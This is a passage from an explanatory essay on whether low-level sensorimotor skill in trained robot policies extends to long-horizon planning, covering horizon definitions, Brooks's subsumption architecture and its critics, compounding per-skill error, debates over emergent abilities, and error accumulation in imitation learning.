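# Whether low-level sensorimotor skill in trained agents extends to long-horizon planning

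## What do "low-level skill" and "long-horizon planning" mean for a learned agent?

Robots and simulated agents can learn to walk, grasp and steer from experience or from recorded examples. Researchers in robotics and machine learning disagree about whether an agent that learns to control its body well for a few seconds also gains the ability to carry out tasks with many dependent steps, or even to reason about things unrelated to bodies. The disagreement is partly about words, because "skill", "horizon", "planning" and "extends" each have several meanings in the literature. A result that settles the question under one meaning can be irrelevant under another.

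### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the learned function that turns what an agent observes into its next action. A robot's observation is usually a few camera images, the positions of its joints and an instruction in words, and its action is a set of motor commands. Nearly all current policies are neural networks.

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its network to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. This method scores an action by the rewards that follow it, however late. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recorded demonstrations, which mostly come from people steering the robot by remote control. Training scores an action only by how closely it matches what the demonstrator did at that moment, so a network that copies well may reproduce the results of a person's foresight without planning ahead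 itself.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a network trained first on images and text from the web, then trained further, usually by imitation, to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a system that expressed robot actions as text tokens. They also note that most VLAs observe only the present moment and keep no record of the past, and that VLAs for handling objects normally output a "chunk" of upcoming actions at once instead of a single command. A related type of model, the world action model, learns to predict future images and robot actions together.

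### Three senses of horizon

For example, in *Task 40* of BEHAVIOR, a Stanford benchmark of a hundred simulated household chores, a two-armed robot has to take a bag of popcorn from the counter, put it in the microwave and heat it. The task's formal definition, *make_microwave_popcorn-0*, has only two goal conditions: cooked popcorn must exist, and the bag must contain it. Opening the microwave door isn't a goal condition, so it is worth doing only because later steps depend on it.

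People steering the robot took 1 minute 48 seconds on average to do the chore. The simulator runs at 30 commands per second, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), an account of their entry in the benchmark's 2026 contest. At that rate, the chore takes about 3,240 commands, or control steps. *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into eight skills, including moving to a place, opening the door and closing it again. The task's horizon, or length, is therefore about 3,240 control steps, 108 seconds or eight skills, depending on the unit.

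These numbers do not rise and fall together across tasks. The popcorn task is short for its benchmark, BEHAVIOR, whose *Dataset* lists an average of 27 skills and 5.9 minutes per demonstration across the hundred chores. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of simulated table-top tasks, measures horizon in subgoals, each a single pick-and-place action, and runs its two robot arms at different command rates.

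| Task | Commands per second | Control steps | Seconds | Skills or subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave popcorn (average human demonstration) | 30 | about 3,240 | 108 | 8 |
| Average of 100 BEHAVIOR chores (human demonstrations) | 30 | about 10,500 | 352 | 27 |
| One placement in *LADDER*, WidowX arm (time limit) | 5 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| One placement in *LADDER*, Franka arm (time limit) | 15 | at least 900 | at least 60 | 1 |

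Moving one object counts as a horizon of one on both arms, but the Franka arm gets at least nine times as many control steps as the other arm to do it.

The choice of unit affects learning. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard objective of reinforcement learning, in which a reward that arrives k decisions later is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number no greater than one. If γ = 0.99, the reward for cooked popcorn, viewed from the first of 3,240 control steps, shrinks to less than a trillionth of its value, which is too small to learn from. If the agent instead makes one decision per skill, the same reward is eight decisions away and keeps 92% of its value.

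Low-level skill means reliable control over a timescale of roughly seconds, such as walking, grasping, or opening a door. The skills that Ma and colleagues cut out of the demonstrations last 16.6 seconds on average, and the averages for different kinds of skill range from 3.2 to 70.9 seconds. A policy can perform a skill well in one task and poorly in another. One VLA that they tested opened doors successfully 9% of the time in the popcorn chore and 78% of the time when cooking hot dogs, so a claim that the robot can open doors is about particular doors, approached from particular positions.

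Two tasks can require the same number of skills but differ in how many of those skills depend on earlier ones. *RoboLongR* (2026), a paper on training robots for long tasks, lists which steps must come before which. Putting an item in a drawer allows only one order (open, place, close), whereas a robot can set out several cups in any order. Setting out eight cups and preparing one bag of popcorn might each take eight skills, but only the popcorn steps must be done in a particular order. A step can also depend on how an earlier one was done. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must use an L-shaped hook to drag a distant object closer. The way it picks up the hook affects whether the object will be within reach afterwards, so a grasp that looks good at the time can ruin a later step.

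### What counts as planning

Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions for their effect on much later steps in a task. An agent can finish a long task without planning. For example, if the kitchen never changed, a robot could make popcorn by replaying 3,240 recorded commands.

Keeping track of one's place in a routine does not count as long-horizon planning either, although it helps a great deal. A closed microwave looks much the same before and after the bag goes in, so a policy that observes only the present cannot reliably tell whether the bag is inside. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) dealt with this kind of ambiguity in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, the runner-up entry in the 2026 contest, by giving their model two seconds of past images and a separate network that estimates how far along the chore is. These additions help the model track its progress, but it remains unclear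 whether any part of the system weighs later consequences.

Guez and colleagues distinguish the mechanism of planning, which is explicit look-ahead, from its effect, which is foresight. They consider a network that has learned to emulate a planning program almost perfectly but does no explicit look-ahead. They do not want to exclude such a network by definition, so they use behaviour to judge whether an agent plans. An agent that plans should cope with a huge variety of unfamiliar layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has extra time to compute before acting.

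Psychologists have a more direct behavioural test, outcome devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. The experimenters then gave them 45 minutes of free access to the same flavour and counted lever presses while the lever delivered nothing, so the mice could not learn the drink's lower value from pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less than they did after free access to a different flavour. Habitual pressing would have persisted regardless of the drink's current value.

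A robot version of this test would change something late in the chore and check whether the robot's early actions change too. Suppose the robot must bring a bowl as well as the popcorn bag, so that both grippers will be full when it reaches the microwave. A policy that plans would open the door before picking up both objects, while one that follows a fixed routine would pick them up first and then be unable to open the door. The test is fair only if no demonstration contains such a case, because otherwise the policy could have copied a second routine.

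Larchenko and colleagues saw very similar failures in their own policy, which learned from demonstrations that solve each chore in a particular order. After skipping a step, the policy sometimes could not continue, for example when it had to open a fridge with both hands full. But it also showed some flexibility. After putting a trash bin down too early, it dropped the can straight in and skipped the usual step of picking the bin up. This is more than a fixed routine, but it is weak evidence of planning, because a policy can respond sensibly to the scene in front of it without taking account of anything a minute away.

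A network's internal activity can provide stronger evidence of planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Their agent plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. They decoded the agent's intended pushes from its internal activity, then steered its behavior by altering that activity. An internal look-ahead that researchers can find and alter is about the strongest evidence of planning there is. However, researchers must guess beforehand which concepts the agent plans with, so a failed search is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't plan.

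A model that predicts the future but doesn't use its predictions to choose actions falls short of this standard. World action models generate images of the future, but the images may play no part in selecting an action. He and colleagues describe experiments on one such model, Fast-WAM, in which removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than skipping it while the robot acted. The benefit seems to have come mostly from what the network learned by predicting, and much less from using the predictions to act.

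### Three things "extends" can mean

In the weakest sense, low-level skills extend to long tasks when another system makes the plan and the skills carry out its steps. In some of the systems in *LADDER*, a vision-language model splits "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate" into two instructions and passes them one at a time to a policy that does no planning. With the best of these arrangements, success rates on simulated tasks with two or more subgoals were 20.6% to 22.7%, compared with 5.2% to 15.8% for the policies alone.

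A stronger sense is that training on short tasks carries over to long ones without an outside planner. The clearest case is a goal-conditioned policy, which is given a state to reach, that trains only on nearby goals and then succeeds on distant ones. Researchers call this horizon generalization. The robot policies in *LADDER* show very little of it. They succeed on 85.4% of tasks with one subgoal, 26.9% with two, and none with five. This drop can't be attributed entirely to a lack of foresight. When a task involves putting a carrot on a plate and also placing a spoon, for example, the order doesn't matter, so a policy that fails may be unable to parse the longer instruction or to start again after the first placement.

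The strongest claim is that motor training improves abstract reasoning, so a network that has learned to open microwaves would get better at Sokoban or arithmetic. Even a large improvement in chores would not directly test this claim. Motor training could even have the opposite effect. Kadam and Parsa report that attaching an untrained action module to a pretrained vision-language model can damage the model's semantic knowledge, and they describe a training method that protects it.

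### Three accounts of where planning comes from

According to the incremental account, planning ability rises smoothly as control becomes more reliable and general. If this is right, every substantial increase in control training should lengthen the tasks an agent can plan for, and there should be no long period in which control improves but planning does not.

On the discontinuous account, planning appears at a threshold or needs a new mechanism, such as a memory or a search procedure. This account predicts that planning ability will stay flat and then jump. The jump has to show up in a measure of planning, because an all-or-nothing score on a chore that requires eight skills can rise sharply while each skill improves only gradually.

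On the separate-source account, planning comes from other data or machinery, above all language pretraining, and not from motor skill. If so, replacing the source of the plans should change an agent's planning even if its motor skill stays fixed, and better motor skill alone should not. This fits a result from Larchenko and colleagues, who handed control on 14 chores to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model. Astra chose goals for the grippers and the base, and a conventional controller converted those goals into motor commands. Counting partial credit, Astra met an average of 0.639 of the goal conditions, compared with 0.108 for their learned policy. But the comparison is lopsided, and the gap does not measure planning alone, because the team mostly picked chores on which the policy was weak, Astra had practised each chore beforehand with human demonstrations to study, and the two systems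 moved the robot in different ways.

The incremental and discontinuous accounts describe whether planning improves gradually or suddenly, while the separate-source account describes what causes the improvement. The separate-source account is compatible with both patterns, since planning that comes from language data could improve gradually and planning that comes from motor training could appear suddenly. A gradual rise in chore success with more robot training therefore does not show that motor skill produced the planning. The cause is especially hard to identify in a VLA, because the same network contains both web knowledge and the results of motor training.

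The contest entries show how easily one could wrongly credit a drop in planning errors to better motor control. On the 50 chores common to both years, the average score of the policy built by Larchenko and colleagues rose from 0.260 in 2025 to 0.371 in 2026. In ten chores that the team reviewed by hand, failed episodes attributed to doing steps in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7. The team traced a substantial share of the 2025 ordering errors to the ends of the demonstrations, where operators had kept moving after the chore was complete. Training on those frames had often led the policy to stop too early, so the team cut them out for 2026. They also relabelled the stages of each chore. They did not measure the effects of the two changes separately, but neither change is an improvement in motor skill.

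## Why did some researchers expect planning to grow out of sensorimotor skill?

The idea predates robots that learn. In the 1970s, most researchers designed intelligent robots as pipelines. One program turned camera images into a symbolic description of the room ("box A is on box B"), a planner searched for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and a motor program carried it out. The planners did well on tidy problems such as stacking blocks, but the robots were slow and failed when the description was wrong or the room changed.

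Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to think that this approach started at the wrong end. In *Rodney Brooks*, a profile in MIT Technology Review, he recalls watching insects hunt, forage and dodge his hand, some with as few as 100,000 neurons. They couldn't be doing the mathematics he was asking of his robots, so he decided their brains must work some other way. He turned this into a general argument in two papers, *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991).

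### The argument from evolution

Brooks bases the argument on how late human reasoning appeared in the history of life. By his figures, single-celled life appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago and humans in about their present form 2.5 million years ago. Agriculture is 19,000 years old and writing less than 5,000. Human reasoning therefore developed in less than a thousandth of the history of life. Brooks infers that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available", meaning the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

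Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related observation in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was "difficult or impossible". His explanation for this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, is also evolutionary. Large parts of the human brain encode about a billion years of experience with sensing and moving, so people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it seems harder than it is because people are still bad at it.

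Moravec also thought that reasoning works only because this older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. That is hard to reconcile with his view that reasoning isn't intrinsically difficult. If reasoning is easy by itself, an engineer can write the planner first and add the body later, but if it depends on sensorimotor knowledge, the body has to come first. Moravec favored starting with the body, and in a comment published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he accused the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and John McCarthy of a "giant mistake" in trying to build only the top layer of intelligence.

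Moravec's alternative was to retrace evolution. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates, and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make reptile-like sensing and movement possible. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he argued that this incremental route requires no great theories, because natural intelligence also evolved in small steps.

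The dates don't support so strong a conclusion. Natural selection isn't directed towards reasoning, so the time that passed before reasoning appeared is a poor measure of how hard the earlier stages are to build. By Brooks's figures, 84% of the history of life passed before the first fish, so most of that time did not go into refining the eyes and limbs of animals. Vision is also far older than writing, yet computers became much better at recognising objects within a couple of years, around 2012. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses this example against Moravec's paradox in his January 2026 essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He adds that nobody has tested the paradox, and that researchers discuss tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, but ignore the many that are easy for both (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices).

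The same history also fits the opposite conclusion. Reasoning may have come late because it needed all the groundwork, after which it followed easily, or because it needed something new, after which progress was fast. Many animals move superbly but show little sign of planning far ahead, which counts against the view that motor skill readily leads to planning.

Brooks knew about this other reading, in which symbols were the key invention and AI researchers can start with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. But the robots in that comparison mostly just had to move around without hitting things. Their failures suggest that symbols are of little use without a good connection to sensors and motors, but not that such a connection will produce symbols.

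### A robot built in layers

Brooks's subsumption architecture follows the order he saw in evolution. Engineers build a simple robot that works, then add layers of behaviour without altering the ones underneath. Each layer connects sensors to motors. The robot has no planner and no central description of the room. Brooks's reason is that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that keeps measuring the room doesn't need to store a copy of it.

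His first robot of this kind, Allen, had sonar sensors, an odometer and three layers of control. The bottom layer kept it from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushed four times as hard as a chair two metres away. The layer added the pushes as vectors, and if the total was large enough, the robot moved in that direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it while it was rolling forward. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away.

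The middle layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it generated a random heading and added it to the pushes from the obstacles. The sum replaced the bottom layer's output, so Allen wandered across the room while still avoiding the furniture. The stopping reflex worked as before.

The top layer used the sonar to find distant places and head for them. Its heading replaced the random one, but the pushes from obstacles still applied, so Allen often strayed off course. The layer therefore monitored the odometer to work out where Allen had gone, and corrected the heading.

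Brooks calls this kind of replacement "suppression". In later versions of the architecture, a suppressing message lasts for two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. When the higher layer stops sending messages, the layer below takes over again.

Behaviours of this sort can look planned. Herbert, a later robot, roamed offices and took empty soda cans from desks. The module that found cans drove the wheels until the arm was in line with a can, but it sent no message to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed when anything broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm pulled back once the hand had a grip. Herbert also took cans that people held out, because its program did not depend on how a can had got there.

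Herbert thus completed a task of several dependent steps without planning. No part of it chose an action for its effect on a later step, and the people who arranged its triggers supplied the foresight. Engineers wrote Herbert's behaviours; the robot did not learn them, and Brooks points out that the work had nothing to do with neural networks. When he writes that a robot's competence improves, he means that engineers have added modules to it. His robots therefore offer no direct evidence about whether a trained policy can succeed on longer tasks than it practised.

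### Where reacting runs out

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh challenges the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts, a figure he attributes to Brooks and his colleagues. Kirsh concedes that reacting is enough when the agent can sense what it needs from where it is, and when actions that look good at the time do no irreversible harm later. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, needs to look closely but not to plan ahead, because a correctly placed piece never spoils a later move.

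Many ordinary activities break these conditions. Kirsh's list includes:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- taking precautions against events beyond the reach of the senses
- following advice or a new recipe, which isn't written from the agent's own point of view
- solving problems, such as how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit a new pot
- creative activity, such as conversation or music, which the surroundings don't dictate

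He accepts that all of these depend on reliable motor control, but argues that such control can't organise the activity as a whole.

One of Kirsh's examples is a household robot that makes a midnight snack. A robot of Brooks's type would open the refrigerator and choose from what it found there. Kirsh would give up a dismal breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, but the robot couldn't make that trade because it considers only the food in front of it.

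Kirsh attributes the late, rapid arrival of higher skills to language. People who can talk can point out abstract features to each other, store precise information and teach it to their children, and culture transmits knowledge much faster than genes do. His explanation resembles the later separate-source account. It accepts that motor skill came first and was necessary, but attributes the acceleration to a different source.

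In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called the difficult cases "representation-hungry" problems. Some involve things that are absent, such as future events, distant places and things that might have happened but didn't. Others involve features too abstract for a simple sensor to detect, because the objects that share them have nothing physical in common. For example, a diamond, a rare stamp and the deed to a house are all valuable but don't look alike.

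### A tray of tea

Kirsh mentions making tea for guests, and a version of this example shows what a purely reactive robot can't do. Suppose a robot in the kitchen can grasp cups, pour tea and carry a tray without mistakes. Either two or four guests are waiting in the parlour, where the robot can't see or hear them, and it has to bring everything in one trip.

The policy π of a purely reactive robot computes each action a from the present observation o alone, so a = π(o). Once there are two cups on the tray, o is the same whether there are two guests or four, so the robot does the same thing in both cases. But it should pick up the tray if there are two guests and fetch another cup if there are four. If both cases are equally likely, no policy, even a random one, can be right more than half the time at this point. Better grasping doesn't help, because the robot still can't tell how many guests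 there are.

Abstract features cause a different problem. If the robot's owner asks for the good cups, these might be the wedding china, the cups without chips or a set that an aunt gave the family, and no single shape or colour identifies them. This part of the objection is weaker than it was in 1994, because neural networks can learn categories from examples even if nobody can define them, and a VLA has learned many such categories from its web training. However, that knowledge doesn't come from motor skill, so it does little to support the view that motor skill is enough.

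### The answer from Brooks's side

The simplest reply is that the robot should go and look. If it can make several trips, it can carry one cup to the parlour, give it to a guest who has none and repeat until everyone has a cup, without ever knowing how many guests there are. This is clumsy but works, and many problems that seem to require planning have similar solutions. The approach fails when looking takes too much effort or comes too late. For example, a robot that has to buy milk before the shop closes can't wait to see who arrives.

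Brooks's robots were also never strictly reactive, because their modules had timers and registers. A robot that had passed through the parlour earlier could solve the tea problem with a register holding the number four. Brooks's best reply to the critics is Toto, a robot he described two years after Kirsh revised his paper.

The robot Toto built a map as it followed walls and corridors. Whenever it detected a new landmark, an unused module came to represent it, and links formed between the modules for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to send Toto somewhere, activation spread from the goal's module along these links and guided the robot from one landmark to the next, although no module contained the whole route.

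One kind of absent thing, a place far beyond the range of Toto's sensors, could therefore affect which way the robot turned. This is arguably planning, within a narrow domain. But the map came from modules that Maja Matarić, who worked on Toto, had added, not from the robot's ability to follow walls. She then added others that helped the robot recover when it got lost, and later a rough estimate of its position. Performance improved gradually with each addition, but the improvement came from machinery that a person had designed for the purpose.

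It is also unclear how far this could extend. A robot that takes a wrong turn in a corridor can usually turn back. Kirsh argues that simple modules can encode a simple future, but become unreliable when the future branches in complicated ways and the agent has to compare the branches.

Brooks also complained more generally about objections of the form "But it can't do X". Nobody faults a medical program for being unable to climb mountains, he wrote, and an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. He wanted the same freedom to work step by step that researchers on symbolic AI already had. This is a reasonable plea for patience, but it doesn't show that the steps lead to planning. Brooks admitted that he was relying on hope, as he thought his opponents were, and that there was "no a priori guarantee" that useful behaviour would always emerge from simple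 parts.

### What became of the programme

In 1990 Brooks listed several problems his approach had to solve soon, including how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate and how to construct behaviours automatically instead of by hand. Researchers have since made a great deal of progress on automatic construction, using reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Getting many behaviours to work together over a long chore is still difficult.

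In 1993 Brooks's group moved from insect-like robots to Cog, a humanoid torso with arms and a head. *Rodney A. Brooks online papers* lists a 1997 article, *From Earwigs to Humans*, whose title reads like a reply to Kirsh. Cog could reach for objects and turn towards people, but it never came close to long-horizon planning.

The approach was more successful in business. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and early Roombas relied on simple reactive behaviours. Cleaning a floor resembles a jigsaw puzzle in Kirsh's sense, because cleaning one patch never makes the next one harder. So although the Roomba is good evidence that reactive behaviour can accomplish a lot, it provides almost no evidence about planning.

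Brooks sounded disappointed in a 2016 interview. "Not much progress was made," he said, according to Artificial Human Companions, a blog about the history of the subsumption architecture. He still works on robots and thinks the body is the hard part. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argues that the humanoid robots now in development won't become dexterous, despite the enormous sums investors are spending to train them. Fortune (2025) reported that he expects successful robots to have wheels and multiple arms in fifteen years.

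If Brooks is right about hands, robots' sensorimotor skill is still incomplete, and nobody should expect planning to have grown out of it yet. This makes his original argument very hard to test, because as long as robots are clumsy, anyone can attribute their poor planning to clumsiness.

Others defend parts of the old position. A minority of philosophers still reject internal representations altogether, and argue that nobody has shown that representation-hungry problems can't be solved without them. Although Narayanan is critical of Moravec's paradox, he suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a system could learn without the older abilities beneath it. He wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research was still very much unsolved. Since then, language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for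 decades. The models learned mostly from text, without first learning to control a body.

Defenders of the groundwork view can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models learned from the results of sensorimotor experience without having any themselves. That may well be true, but then a robot could also get its planning secondhand, from a language model, and wouldn't have to develop it by learning to move.

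## How reliable must each skill be before a long task succeeds?

Simple arithmetic suggests that even slight clumsiness is enough to ruin a long task.

Suppose a task needs n skills in a fixed order, the robot succeeds at each one with probability p regardless of what came before, and a single failure ends the attempt. The robot then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Solving pⁿ = 0.5 gives the task length at which it succeeds half the time, n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

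| Success rate per skill (p) | Skills in a task completed half the time | Success on a 50-skill task | Average skills completed, out of 50, before a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 7 | 0.5% | 9 |
| 0.95 | about 14 | 8% | 18 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 61% | 39 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | 95% | 49 |

When each skill's success rate p is close to 1, the number of skills a robot can complete in a row half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate per skill, so a robot that fails a tenth as often can do tasks ten times as long. The average BEHAVIOR chore has 27 skills. To finish it half the time, a robot needs a 97.5% success rate on each skill, and to finish it nine times out of ten it needs 99.6%.

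### Why steady progress can look like a jump

If training raises each skill's success rate, p, from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, success on the 50-skill task never exceeds 0.5%. If the team then runs 20 trials, there is about a 90% chance that all of them fail, and the team could easily conclude that the robot lacks some essential ability. Raising p by another 0.09, to 0.99, increases success on the task to 61%.

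This is the best argument for the incremental account. The robot does the same things with fewer mistakes, which is enough to explain the jump without a new mechanism. The last column of the table rises much more evenly, so a score with partial credit would have shown the progress earlier.

However, the argument is about execution. The robot in this example follows an order that somebody gave it, so its success on long tasks improves without any improvement in planning.

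### The same argument about language models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, often with little sign of improvement at sizes in between. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. Their reasoning is the same as above, with tokens (the words, fragments of words or digits that a model outputs) in place of skills. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L. As p increases, p^L stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the expected number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls steadily.

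"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability can come from the way answers are graded. It used four models of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With all-or-nothing grading, the larger models seemed to suddenly gain the ability to produce answers of four or five digits. When the same answers were graded by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. A larger set of test questions also showed that the small models scored above zero. On BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks, two metrics that give no partial credit accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The paper also produced a sudden jump in image classifiers' scores by giving them credit only if they labelled every image in a group correctly.

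Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, and they don't rule out genuine emergence. The 2022 paper also used partial-credit metrics on three tasks, and the jumps remained. But partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth metric. BLEU, one of the metrics used in the paper, counts matching word sequences and can score a perfect three-word answer as zero because the answer contains no four-word sequence.

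Smooth metrics can mislead too. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model answering 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, a squared error on the probabilities a model gives to each option. If questions have four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5. One that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Counting the skills a robot completes has the same problem. A robot that carries out seven of the eight popcorn skills but leaves the bag on the counter may be one small fix away from success, or it may not have learned what the microwave is for.

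The debate has since moved towards a compromise. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains only some of the jumps, because researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in networks' internal representations. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output change abruptly at the same point in training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checks before claiming emergence, such as switching to a continuous score, separating tasks by difficulty and looking for internal changes that precede the visible jump.

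For a robot, the obvious check is to measure each skill's success rate, p. If p rises smoothly for each skill and multiplying these rates reproduces the success curve for the whole task, the multiplication accounts for any apparent jump in that curve. Claims that new behaviours appear at a critical network depth need the same check.

### Second chances and uneven difficulty

Real robots don't always have to stop at the first failure. If a robot notices that it has missed a grasp and tries again, and the second try is independent of the first, its success rate on that skill rises from 0.90 to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, the same as if the skill's failure rate had been cut tenfold. With one retry for every skill, success on the 50-skill task rises from 0.5% to 61%, and with two retries it reaches 95%.

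Retrying works only if the failure is reversible. If half of the failures are irreversible, like dropping an egg, one retry raises p to only 0.945 and success on the task to only 6%. A robot that misjudges where a glass is will probably misjudge it again, so the second try may be less likely to succeed than the first.

Skills also differ in difficulty, so a chain of them succeeds less often than their average success rate suggests. The VLA that opened the microwave door in 9% of attempts would make popcorn only 8% of the time even if it performed each of the other seven skills with 99% reliability. Its average success rate per skill would be 88%, for which pⁿ would give a 35% chance of making popcorn.

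Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose p is 0.99 in half of all kitchens and 0.90 in the other half. Using the average, 0.945, we would expect 6% success on a task of 50 skills, but the true figure is 31%, nearly all of it from the easy kitchens. The risk of failure at each skill also seems to decline as the task goes on, even though it is constant within each kitchen, because the attempts still running near the end are mostly in easy kitchens.

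Researchers have tested this part of the model mostly on language-model agents, which attempt tasks of very different lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results on software tasks well. This is the pⁿ model with time in place of the number of skills. It implies that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

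Ord later changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Agents do better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict, and worse on short ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern, as with the kitchens. A declining curve therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

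Other agents do worse than pⁿ predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 episodes. Qwen3 30B, one of the ten, succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. Long tasks were about four times the length, so pⁿ predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33%, but the model managed only 22%. Across all ten models, though, average success levelled off at about half on the two longest groups of tasks, which is better than pⁿ predicts. The formula is a reasonable first guess, but its errors are large and go in both directions.

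### When one skill spoils the next

The model also treats p as a property of the skill alone, but p depends on where the previous skill left the robot. Multiplying probabilities is still correct if each one is the chance of success from the states that earlier skills produce. Labs often measure the chance of success from a convenient starting position instead.

Yokoyama, Clegg and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *ASC* (Adaptive Skill Coordination). They used reinforcement learning in simulation to train navigating, picking and placing skills for Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. In separate lab tests, Spot reached its goal in all nine navigation trials and picked up the object in all 18 picking trials. The team then had it tidy an apartment and a lab by running navigate, pick, navigate and place in a fixed order. It succeeded in 44 of 60 episodes.

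Under the pⁿ model, that result implies a success rate of about 92.5% per skill. The lab tests were small enough that they could have missed a failure rate of about 7.5%. However, the team attributed most of the failures to hand-offs between skills, in which the robot stopped somewhere that was fine for navigation but awkward for picking or placing.

Better navigation didn't solve this. When the team replaced the learned skill with conventional navigation and a detailed map, the robot succeeded in 43 episodes. Part of the trouble was that the learned skill kept the robot away from obstacles, including the table holding the object.

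To solve this, the team left the three skills unchanged and trained two more policies. A coordination policy selects which skill to run based on the robot's observations, so it can return to navigation if the robot is too far from the table. With this policy, the robot succeeded in 54 of 60 episodes. A corrective policy controls the robot directly when none of the skills suits the situation, and with both policies the robot succeeded in 59. The improvement was smaller in simulation, where success over 1,500 episodes rose from 87.8% to 94.9%. An earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Skill Coordination for Robotic Mobile Manipulation*, mentions that previous chained systems placed five objects in a row less than 60% of the time, with many hand-off errors.

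So a robot can get much better at a long task without improving at any of its original skills, which counts against the idea that success at long tasks follows from better individual skills. But the additions involved little planning. The coordination policy began by copying the fixed order, then mostly learned when to depart from it.

### How small errors build up in imitation learning

Errors also accumulate within a skill, from one control step to the next. Imitation learning makes this worse because the demonstrations mostly show what to do when things are going well. A small mistake can put the robot in a situation the demonstrator never encountered, where it is more likely to make another.

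*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on how many steps of a task a policy's mistakes can spoil. The policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. In a task of T steps, it could first go wrong at any step, with a probability of at most ε each time, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps if the policy never recovers. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most T²ε, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. For 3,240 steps of popcorn-making and an error rate of one in 10,000, the policy would make about one mistake every three attempts if it stayed close to the demonstrations, but the bound allows about 1,050 spoiled steps per attempt.

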